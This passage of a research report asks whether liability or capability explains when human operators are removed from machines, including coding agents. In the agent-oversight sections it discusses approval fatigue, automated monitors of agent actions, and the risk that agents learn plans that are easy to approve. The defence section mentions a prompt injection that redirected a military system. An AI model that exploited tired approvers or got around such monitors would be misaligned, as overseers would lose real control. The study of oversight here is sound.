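| Compulsory insurance for all the hotels' losses, with premiums that reflect approval | 98% | 98% | 4 |
| The same insurance with a flat premium | 20% | 20% | 12 |
| Present contracts, but the insurer excludes unapproved actions | 20% | 28% | 8.6 |
| Deployer with $50,000 and no insurance | 5% | 5% | 42 |

These predictions use invented numbers, so the order of the rows matters more than the figures. Suppose a firm's agent would cause ten losses per million tasks if it worked without human approval. Under present contracts, the firm stops requiring approval because its own cost falls from $2.40 to $2.00 a task, but the total cost to all parties rises from $4 to $10 a task.

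A deployer that must pay for every loss its agent causes should keep human approval in place until the agent no longer needs it. The effect of developer liability depends on whether the developer can charge customers for the added risk of switching approval off, or refuse to allow it. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers can do either, because it can see whether approval is on, but one that publishes its model for download can't. Strict developer liability such as the CLAIM Act's should therefore preserve approval for hosted agents but do little for agents built on downloadable models, at least where the deployer isn't also liable.

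The SAFE AI Act draft could have a different effect, depending on how courts read "unintended". If a person approved an action, the developer could argue that somebody intended it. The developer would then pay mainly when nobody had approved, so it would want approval to continue even after the agent became safer without it. This is the only rule in the table that produces the delay in the weak claim. It would also reward approval that prevents no losses. Suppose the engineer approves everything without reading it, so that the agent causes five losses per million tasks with or without approval. Approval would still cut the combined costs of the firm and the developer from $5 to $3.10 a task, because most of the loss would fall back on the hotels. The engineer would be close to a moral crumple zone, since the approval would protect the developer from liability without making the agent safer.

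A product liability bill drafted by the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists "human control mechanisms" among the things a court should consider when deciding whether a model is defective. A developer might therefore keep approval prompts because they look good in court, even if they do little to prevent harm. Negligence law may already encourage this, if juries treat human approval as a sign of care without asking whether it works.

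Protecting developers from liability, as in the RISE Act, barely changes the firm's decision in the example, because the developer's contract already protects the developer. It would have a larger effect on strangers, who never agreed to that contract, and on the developer's incentive to build a safer agent. If developers tested less as a result, agents would need human approval for longer, but deployers would have only slightly more reason to provide it.

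Compulsory insurance ensures that the hotels are compensated, but it preserves human approval only if the premium depends on whether a company keeps it. A flat premium would not preserve it, and neither would a no-fault fund that charged every company the same fee.

The greatest danger comes from judgment-proof deployers, which don't have enough money to pay for the losses their agents cause. A firm with $50,000 would drop human approval even if its agent were ten times as dangerous as the level at which dropping it makes sense, and raising the firm's liability wouldn't change that. For such firms, compulsory insurance or developer liability should reduce the danger much more than another claim against the deployer.

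The new EU directive may allow a test of these predictions. Developers will be strictly liable when a defective agent destroys a consumer's private files, but not when it destroys a company's records. Compensation can fall if the victim was partly to blame, for instance by approving the deletion. If liability affects when developers remove approval prompts, those selling in Europe should keep them longer in consumer versions than in business versions. But consumers may also be less skilled than businesses at supervising an agent, so a better test would compare consumer versions of the same agent sold inside and outside the EU.

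## Where human approval of AI agents is being dropped

Coding agents provide the best record of how human approval is being dropped, because their developers can see when an agent asks for permission and how the user answers. Most of the public data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex. Both companies benefit when people let agents do more on their own, so their figures should be read with some caution.

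### How approval prompts work

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. According to OpenAI's documentation, a separate approval policy sets when Codex has to ask, for example before acting outside the sandbox.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Users also rejected 39% of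 the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, so they were still willing to overrule an agent on what it should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions, with people making about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it.

Many users had also bypassed the approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

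On 14 August Anthropic made an automated check of agent actions the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. OpenAI had introduced a similar option in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that sessions using OpenAI's option stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

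An agent in one of these modes takes risky steps in ordinary work without asking anyone, which meets the last section's definition of removal. Some users still watch the screen and interrupt, so they have only moved from approving steps to watching them.

### How long agents run unattended

Most users don't leave an agent alone for long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only the longest stretches changed much. The top 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

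Staff at the AI companies go much further. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the total hours each OpenAI employee's agents worked in a day. In June 2026 the median was 2.5 hours and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents running at once. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

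These employees know the agents unusually well, and those at OpenAI can use them without limit, so ordinary companies may not follow soon. But someone whose agents work a combined 71 hours a day can't watch them all, and can only review results or respond when an agent asks for help. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from trying to supervise several agents at once.

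### Better models, tired users or cheap mistakes

Human approval has declined partly because models have improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can reliably handle alone now doubles about every four months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

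But people also drop manual approval more often as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic also notes that the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly across model releases, and infers that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. Better models could still explain both patterns, because experienced users had been through more model releases, and people take time to trust a new model, which would smooth out any jump.

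A coding study by Anthropic provides more direct evidence that users get tired. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Improvements in the model can't explain this drop because it happened within a single session.

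The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers refused. The table applies these results to the last section's invented figures, in which each disaster costs $1 million and approval costs $2 of staff time per task. It assumes an unchecked agent would cause ten disasters per million tasks.

| Who checks | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Expected loss per task |
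|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | $10.00 |
| A tester | 143 | $8.64 |
| The automated check | 937 | $1.10 |
| Both | 943 | $1.04 |

Without the automated check, a tester's approval would save $1.36 a task but cost $2. With the check, even a perfect human approver could save at most another $1.10. On these numbers, a firm would drop approval even if it bore every loss, so its share of losses doesn't affect the decision.

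The experiment probably understates how careful people are with their own work, though. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so the liability explanation would predict careless approval. Without the automated check, an approver would only have to stop 20% of dangerous commands to be worth the $2, and a programmer protecting a year's work might well stop that many.

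Data from real sessions point the same way as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

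The remaining explanation is that people stop approving an agent's actions when they have little to lose from its mistakes. A self-employed programmer who stops approving commands saves time but loses their own work if the agent wipes the project. An employee saves time too, but the employer bears the loss, so this explanation predicts that employees will drop approval sooner. The closest evidence available doesn't show this. Johnston and colleagues found that about 36% of individual users and 33% of organisations' users ran agents in parallel during one week in June. However, running agents in parallel is only a rough proxy for dropping approval, and some employers restrict what their staff's agents can do.

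In August, Anthropic kept manual approval as the default on its enterprise plan, though not for smaller customers, to give administrators time to review the change. This leaves the decision to the firm that would pay for an accident, but software companies usually introduce changes to large customers this way anyway.

The developers' behaviour is some evidence against liability being the deciding factor. An approval prompt helps a developer blame the user, as the last section explained, so a developer worried about lawsuits should want to keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI both built ways to skip it, and Anthropic made its version the default. But their contracts may already protect them well enough against their own customers. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it could cite that advice if a change goes wrong.

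### When approval wears out the approver

Anthropic responded to inattentive approvers by no longer asking for their approval. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that developers should instead help people get better at overseeing agents. Their central claim is that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight requires.

The argument is that a user must get their own work done while also judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Because it is usually right, the user starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over months, the user does less of the underlying work and gets worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the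 more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add a risk specific to AI. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a small trial in which 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to analyse a dataset and recommend a policy. At four points the analysis allowed two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when asked to justify their choices. Agreeing was not a mistake,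 since both options were defensible, but a reviewer who agrees this readily without noticing the agent's influence is a weak safeguard when the agent is wrong.

The most natural objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. The objection still has some support. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may have learned to step in when it matters. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is also weaker than the evidence for tiredness, since much of it comes from other kinds of AI use or from people's own reports. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, for example, an interviewee at a bank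 described employees who had handed their thinking to AI and could no longer evaluate what it produced.

Others expect that better explanations from the agent will solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues think these would help without being enough, because a tired user has to read the explanations too. They recommend planting known errors to see whether the approver catches them, enforcing breaks, having people regularly do the work without AI, and choosing approvers who don't benefit from saying yes. With most coding agents, the approver does benefit, because they are the one waiting for the action to finish.

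If Mitchell and colleagues are right, both explanations for removal become harder to test. The capability explanation compares a machine working alone with the same machine plus an operator. If the operator gets worse, the standard falls, and the machine can become "good enough" to work alone without improving.

Liability can reward approval that prevents no losses, so a firm may keep an approver for legal reasons for years after the approver has stopped making a difference. The date on which the firm drops approval would then be poor evidence of when people stopped controlling the machine. A study comparing removal dates across industries would have to measure what approvers catch, as Anthropic's experiment did, before counting them as oversight.

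### Work that somebody has to sign

Anthropic could drop its approval prompts by changing a setting, but a law firm needs a lawyer's signature on a court filing. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and law behind it. The rule applies however the lawyer produced the document.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited six court decisions that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. LoDuca was not a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, because he could have discovered the problem by looking up any of the six cases.

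A $5,000 fine is a weak incentive to check citations. If checking a filing takes a hypothetical $300 of a lawyer's time, the fine makes checking worthwhile only when an unchecked filing has more than a 6% chance of being fined. Embarrassment and lost clients probably matter more. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and publicity weren't deterring lawyers, and removed three lawyers from the case over invented citations. One had used ChatGPT, and the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them. The signing rule kept lawyers responsible in all these cases, but they still didn't check the citations.

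In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The software drafts letters and court documents and guides the client through the claim. It needs the client's approval before each step, and it may not propose case law, where invented citations are a known risk. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces, and the firm must carry professional insurance. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, planned to check every output at first and later only a sample.

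If the solicitor checked a sample of documents instead of all of them, most documents would no longer get a solicitor's review, but the same people would be accountable. This is some evidence that making a professional responsible isn't enough to keep them checking the work. Capability explains Garfield's limits better than liability does, since the regulator approved a narrow, repetitive kind of claim and excluded the task that language models were known to get wrong.

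Americans can sign their own tax returns, and millions prepare them with software instead of an accountant. The software calculates the tax from the user's answers and files the return. The taxpayer signs, owes the tax and usually pays any penalty. In *Lam v. Commissioner* (2010), the US Tax Court held that accidentally misusing tax software is no defence to penalties. Software companies could therefore replace accountants without taking on most of their liability, which fits the liability explanation. But tax software also became popular because ordinary returns follow fixed rules and an accountant costs more.

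A company can't sign its own audit, because investors rely on the auditor's independence. In Britain, a named senior auditor must sign each audit report on the audit firm's behalf. This rule keeps a person in the process, as required signatures do for radiologists' reports, but it doesn't show how much that person checks. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, found that the six largest firms weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

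### Article 14 and its postponed start

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of who would pay for an accident. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and education, and some safety components of products. An ordinary coding agent usually doesn't count as high-risk.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For most systems, neither article requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match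 before anyone acts on it.

Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically follow them. A firm could satisfy Article 14 on paper by giving a trained employee a stop button that they never have reason to press.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act competes with liability as an explanation for why firms keep human oversight, because a firm can't avoid it through insurance or an indemnity. If a bank's supplier promised to cover every loss from a lending system, the bank would bear none of the losses, but the system would still need human oversight.

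These Article 14 duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay makes it easier to distinguish the effects of liability from those of regulation, because the EU's revised Product Liability Directive now takes effect almost a year before the first of these duties. If developers of high-risk systems add human checks early in 2027, liability is a plausible reason, but if they wait until late 2027, regulation is more likely. The timing would be imperfect evidence, because large firms prepare for new rules well in advance, and some will have started before the postponement.

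### A legal limit in defence

A defence company's experience suggests that a legal requirement can matter more than capability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, including the military surveillance architect mentioned in the first section. In the paper's paraphrase, the architect said explicitly that the binding constraint was the national law requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions, not the technology, and expected that law to change rapidly in an active war.

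This is the view of one architect, who builds such systems and has no say over the law. The same interview gives reasons to doubt that the technology was ready. In an internal test, hidden instructions made the company's system talk about puppies instead of ships, and the only remedy the architect could offer was a full reset that erased everything the system had learned.

The law in question concerns responsibility for killing, not compensation, so the company can't remove the human by agreeing to pay for mistakes. It overlaps with criminal liability because a responsible person could face punishment.

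## The cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases. A machine counts as capable if there is public evidence that it could do the job alone in the conditions where people used it. A question mark means the entry is uncertain. The fourth column gives the share of losses borne by whoever decided to keep or restore the operator. That is the carmaker for private cars and the truck maker PACCAR for Aurora's trucks.

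| Operator | Machine capable alone? | Did the operator leave? | Share of losses after removal | Who held a veto | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer, Boeing 737 (US) | Yes, 1967 | Yes, by 1981 | Same | FAA, then pilots' unions | Union agreements |
| Second airline pilot | Not shown | No | About the same | EASA and FAA | Capability, as regulators judge it |
| Driver, Paris Line 1 | Yes, 2003? | Yes, 2011–13 | About the same | Unions, which settled | Capability and ageing equipment |
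| Operator, Victoria line | Not shown | No | Slightly lower? | Unions | Narrow tunnels and unions? |
| Driver, Rio Tinto ore trains | Yes, 2017? | Yes, from 2018 | Same | Rail safety regulator | Capability |
| Conductor, US freight trains | Unknown | No | Same | Federal Railroad Administration | Regulator, with union support |
| Driver, mine haul trucks | Yes, 2008? | Yes, from 2008, at some mines | About the same | Mine regulators, weakly | Fleet size and wages |
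| Driver watching the road, Level 3 cars | Yes, 2021? | Yes, 2021, but Mercedes reversed it by 2026 | Higher | Type-approval authorities | Approval at first, then cost? |
| Safety driver, Waymo | Yes, 2020? | Yes, 2020 | About the same | California regulators | Capability |
| Safety driver, Cruise | No? | Left 2022, returned 2024 | About the same | California DMV | Regulator, after a software fault |
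| Safety monitor, Tesla in Austin | Not shown | Yes, 2026 | About the same? | Texas, weakly | Capability? |
| Observer, Aurora trucks | Yes, 2025? | Left and returned, May 2025 | Higher? | No regulator | Prototype parts or fear of lawsuits? |
| Specialist reading eye photographs (US) | Yes, 2018 | Yes, 2018, at few clinics | About the same, because the maker indemnifies clinics | FDA | FDA for the date, payment for the slow spread |
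| Radiologist (US) | Unknown | No | Higher under some insurance policies | FDA | Regulation and liability together |
| Anaesthetist, Sedasys | Yes, 2011? | Partly, from 2013; returned by 2016 | Higher? | FDA | Hospitals paid, health insurers saved |
| Person approving a coding agent's actions | Yes, 2026? | Yes, by default in 2026 | About the same | None for most uses | Capability and tired users |
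| Human in a military surveillance system | Doubtful | No | Not relevant | National law | Legal veto |

The strong claim is that liability predicts removal better than capability does. A crude test is to guess each outcome from a single column, leaving out the military row because damages play no part in it. Guessing that operators leave for good unless their departure raises the share of losses is right in 12 of the other 16 rows. Guessing that they leave for good whenever the machine is capable is also right in 12, so this test doesn't support the strong claim.

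Whether a regulator or union was still refusing to allow removal is a slightly better guide, correct in 13 rows. Some of those rows are correct automatically, though, because operators can usually be removed only once the regulator has agreed.

In all four rows where the share rises, the operator stayed or came back, which is the best evidence for liability. But only the entry for private cars is reasonably firm, and each of the four cases has another plausible explanation. If the shares for Aurora's trucks and Sedasys actually stayed the same, liability would correctly predict the outcome in 10 rows instead of 12.

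### Which of the telling observations exist

The clearest of the first section's five telling observations would be a deployer keeping the human operator of a capable machine because of liability. American radiology comes closest, since some insurers won't cover a scan that no doctor has reviewed. But the cases don't include a hospital that had software cleared for use without a doctor and still made a radiologist sign because its insurance had such a clause.

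The evidence that firms with a legal shield remove operators too early is also weak. The railway in the Lac-Mégantic disaster couldn't pay for the harm it caused, but its train wasn't automated. Texas changed its law shortly before Tesla removed its monitors, but Tesla had been planning to remove them for years. Firms that let coding agents work unattended have contracts that limit their losses, but automated checks work well enough that it isn't clear these firms acted too early. Cruise probably removed its operators too early, but it had no known shield, which suggests that it overestimated its cars.

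It is hard to compare the same machine under different liability rules because the permits usually differ too, as they do for Tesla in Texas and California. There is much more evidence from cases where liability stayed the same but operators were removed at different times, so liability can't explain the difference. Examples include U.S. airlines flying the 737, metro lines in Paris and mines in Western Australia.

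Operators came back at Cruise, in Aurora's trucks, in Mercedes's cars and in some Cessna Citation jets. None of these returns followed a court ruling or an insurer's withdrawal. Regulators ordered two of them, and Aurora's is the only one where a company that may have feared lawsuits asked for a person to return.

Legislators have changed liability while the machines stayed the same. Western Australia created the offence of industrial manslaughter, Germany let drivers look away from the road, and American states protected people who use defibrillators from liability. None of these changes had an obvious effect on the removal of human operators, but they were poor tests of liability's influence. The Australian offence applied with or without a driver, German carmakers still lacked type approval, and defibrillators were scarce. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is too new to have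 produced results.

### Hospitals' electronic records

Economists have studied changes in liability with much larger samples. Their studies measure whether firms adopted or invented a technology, or how carefully people used it. They don't measure when operators were removed, so they can support the claim only indirectly.

Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, examined why American hospitals were slow to replace paper records. An electronic record can help a hospital defend itself, but it also stores the time of every entry. In one case, these times cast doubt on whether an anaesthetist had been in the room throughout an operation. From 1996, some states adopted rules that made it easier for people suing a hospital to obtain such data.

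Miller and Tucker followed 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007 and estimated the chance that a hospital without electronic records would adopt them in a given year. On average it was 3.3%. After a state adopted one of the new rules, the chance was about 1.1 percentage points, or a third, lower than they would have expected from other states and years. The effect was largest for small hospitals, and it was larger in states with bigger malpractice payouts for the kinds of mistake that electronic records can document.

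Several checks suggest that the rules caused the fall. Miller and Tucker found no effect when they pretended that each rule had started one, two or three years earlier. The rules also had no significant effect on hospitals' purchases of financial software, which doesn't create medical evidence. The rules mostly grew out of lawsuits against banks, so hospitals' attitudes to technology probably didn't prompt them.

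The main weakness is that the estimate is imprecise. It is only slightly more than twice its standard error, so the true reduction could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly two-thirds. The new rules also came with publicity and training for lawyers, which may have frightened hospitals more than the rules did.

Some results count against a simple liability explanation. Limits on malpractice damages directly reduce what a hospital may owe, but they had no clear effect on adoption. The estimates can't rule out a moderate effect, however. Other kinds of law also mattered. In related work, Miller and Tucker found 24% lower adoption in states with stricter medical privacy laws, according to the University of Virginia.

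### Implants that lost their suppliers

In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Injured patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Makers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened to all other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints.

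They compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices, although the two had followed similar trends before. The decline grew as more suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Polymer patenting didn't fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress exempted these suppliers from most such lawsuits, and implant patenting recovered gradually four or five years later.

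The failed implants may also have reduced patenting by frightening patients and other implant makers. Galasso and Luo addressed this by comparing American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but had better access to foreign polymers. The American firms' patents fell significantly more. A bigger weakness for the question of operators is that patents are only distantly related to staffing decisions. The recovery after 1998 is also only suggestive, since Galasso and Luo didn't try to estimate the law's effect precisely.

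The study is still useful because the party that pulled out was a supplier, whose profit from implants was small compared with what it might have to pay. PACCAR could have been in a similar position when it asked Aurora to put someone in the driver's seat. A table that records only the deployer's share of liability would leave out delays in removing operators that come from a supplier's liability.

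Liability doesn't always discourage new technology. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reviews earlier work that linked greater liability to more innovation. In the 1980s, large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, and states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims later produced fewer medical device patents. A likely reason is that liability makes safer products more valuable.

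Their own study covers 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to submit new products of that type to the FDA. The drop usually lasted about seven years before submissions recovered. Patenting never slowed, and the later devices appeared to be safer. If the removal of human operators followed the same pattern, lawsuits would delay it for some years and lead to a better machine, so both liability and capability would seem to explain when it happened.

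### Old aircraft and their pilots

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft could be sued over planes they had built decades earlier. AIN's *Remembering GARA 30 Years Later Law Changed Trajectory* (2024) reports that deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993, and that most people blamed product liability, though many factors contributed. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protects manufacturers from product liability claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old.

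Production rose afterwards, and Cessna started making small piston aircraft again. Industry groups usually cite this, but it is weak evidence by itself because the law didn't leave out any similar group of manufacturers to compare against.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found a better test in the law's age limit. When an aircraft turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the manufacturer, but the aircraft doesn't change. They first described the owner's incentives in a simple model. Let *m* be the manufacturer's share of the loss *L* from an accident, and Π the chance of avoiding one. Π rises with *e*, the owner's effort to be careful, which costs the owner *g(e)*. The owner keeps taking more care until

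(1 − m)·L·Π′(e) = g′(e)

The left side is what the owner saves by taking a little more care, and the right side is the cost of that care. Care saves the owner nothing if the manufacturer pays for everything (*m* = 1). If the manufacturer pays nothing (*m* = 0), the owner bears the whole loss and takes the right amount of care. We should therefore expect owners to become more careful when their aircraft turn 18.

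They apparently did. In Helland and Tabarrok's sample of 20,000 aircraft from the national register, covering 1982 to 2003, the chance of an accident in a given year fell by about 11% for aircraft that the 1994 law exempted. The fall was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 later. When they tested for the effect of an imaginary law in 1987, they found no such fall. Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) quotes a later version of the paper, which puts the fall at 13.6% and attributes much of it to modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions.

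The strictest comparison, between aircraft aged 17 and 19, showed a fall of about 15% that wasn't statistically significant. It is also unclear how completely the law removed liability. Helland and Tabarrok thought injured people could rarely recover their losses from anyone else, while AVweb's *GARA* says the law shifted much of the liability to other aviation businesses. AVweb also describes a court ruling that a revised flight manual can restart the 18-year period, which makes the cutoff less clear.

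The aircraft kept their pilots throughout, so the study doesn't measure removal, but it suggests that who pays for accidents can change how safely a human operator works. In example (a) of the first section, the firm removes the operator once the machine has fewer than 2.5 accidents per million trips. If greater liability cut the operator's accident rate by 11%, that threshold would fall to about 2.3. The 11% is an upper estimate of the safety improvement, because people who fly less have fewer accidents without becoming safer per trip.

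### Doctors who follow the crowd

Changes in how courts define negligence may matter as much as changes in damages. Healthcare Economist's *Malpractice Public Policy* (2026) summarises a study by Mushinski and Zahran of vaginal births after caesarean sections in the United States from 1990 to 2002. Some states judge doctors against national practice, and others against local practice. Doctors under a national standard were slower to adopt a new practice before it became the national norm, and quicker afterwards.

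Removing human operators could follow the same pattern. The first hospital to let software read scans alone would depart from normal practice, which would worry its lawyers. If most hospitals later did the same, a hospital that still paid radiologists to read every scan could switch without legal danger, and might even have to defend not switching. Negligence law would then delay the first removals and speed up the later ones. The main weakness of the comparison is that Mushinski and Zahran studied a medical decision in which a doctor was present either way.

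### Telephone operators

Few studies measure the removal of operators directly, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) does so for the American telephone company AT&T. In 1889, inventors produced a mechanical switch that could connect calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in November 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in June 1978.

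A misdirected call seldom injures anyone, so liability is an unlikely cause of the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute it to the operators' central place in the business. Connecting calls affected billing, prices, equipment and relations with customers, and AT&T had to change all of these before automatic switching was useful. Even then, it was profitable only in large exchanges, where there were too many possible connections for people to handle. Small towns had to wait until the equipment improved or their exchanges grew.

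AT&T was unusual in being a regulated monopoly, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation gave it reasons to invest in equipment. It also had plenty of money and made its own switches. Most of the delays in the table are shorter than AT&T's, so we should be wary of treating a long delay as evidence of liability.

### Firms that choose their own liability

Waymo illustrates the most important objection to the liability explanation, which is that a good machine may lead a company both to accept liability and to remove its operators early.

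The studies of aircraft and hospital records best answer this objection, because nobody chooses when an aircraft turns 18 and hospitals didn't write the evidence rules. Liability still affected behaviour in both cases, so the objection can't account for every effect. It remains a serious problem for several rows of the table. For example, the maker of the eye test chose to indemnify clinics. Without that indemnity, the row would count against liability, leaving the liability explanation correct in 11 of the 16 rows.

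### One authority, two rules

The same authority may change who pays and who may operate on the same day, and a permit can even change liability by itself. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides many state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over such devices became less common after the ruling. The manufacturer of a new device now gains protection from those state-law claims on the day the device is approved.

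The same ruling suggests a reply, because devices already on sale in 2008 had been approved before the Court settled the question. Their makers' liability fell while their permission to sell stayed the same. Researchers could look for similar cases elsewhere, such as in the EU, where the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive but the duties on human oversight stayed in law.

This approach works only where a permit is already in force. Until the law changes, a test should leave out machines that cannot legally run without a human operator. One example is the military system subject to what *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* calls "a hard constraint".

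### Well-known cases

The table includes these cases largely because journalists, courts and regulators wrote about them, so it mostly omits machines whose operators were removed without dispute. This is a much bigger problem for the strong claim than for the weak one, which needs only one good example.

Cases become famous through deaths, lawsuits and strikes, so a list of famous cases should include too many where liability mattered. Even so, liability doesn't predict removal better than capability does in the table, which is some evidence against the strong claim. But famous cases also come from heavily regulated industries, so vetoes probably look more important here than they would in a random sample.

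It is better to study complete groups, such as every American airline that flew the 737, every large mine or every telephone exchange, because no one chose their members for having an interesting story. However, members of a complete group within one country are often subject to the same liability rules, so comparing them is more useful for ruling out liability as the cause of a difference than for measuring liability's effect.

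### Dating capability by the removal

The main public evidence that Rio Tinto's trains, the early haul trucks and Aurora's trucks could run alone is that companies ran them alone. If we treat removing the operator as proof of capability, capability will always seem to explain the removal. Machines that have kept their operators lack this evidence, so they are likely to be marked "unknown" or "not shown" in the second column.

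Nobody has properly tested the Victoria line's trains, American freight trains or radiology software running alone, and the tie between capability and liability depends partly on these three cases. If all three were good enough to run with fewer people, capability would be right in only 9 of the 16 rows, while liability would still be right in 12.

The best reply is that independent evidence does exist for some machines. The eye test had a clinical trial before any clinic relied on it, and the FAA certified the 737 for two pilots years before some airlines agreed to fly it that way. Where no such evidence exists, researchers should try several dates for when the machine became capable and see whether the answer changes. For AT&T, they could count from the invention in 1889, the first installation in 1919, or the year switching became profitable in each town. The delay in removing operators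 would then range from almost nothing to 89 years.

### The dataset a proper test would need

A proper test would follow individual workplaces, such as hospitals, mines or depots, from before the machine arrived, including those that never removed their operators and those that brought them back. *Answering the Call of Automation* is a useful model. It compares American cities by when AT&T replaced their operators between 1920 and 1940, when machines took over more than half of the network. It examines what happened to young women's jobs, but the same kind of record could help explain why AT&T replaced each city's operators when it did.

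Researchers would need to know exactly what the operator did in each workplace and year. Mitchell and colleagues trace the "human in the loop" to several traditions. In aviation the person prevents accidents, in weapons the person authorises an attack, and in machine learning the person's responses help train the system. Someone who only provides training data isn't an operator, and researchers should record separately the date when a person moves from approving actions to watching a screen.

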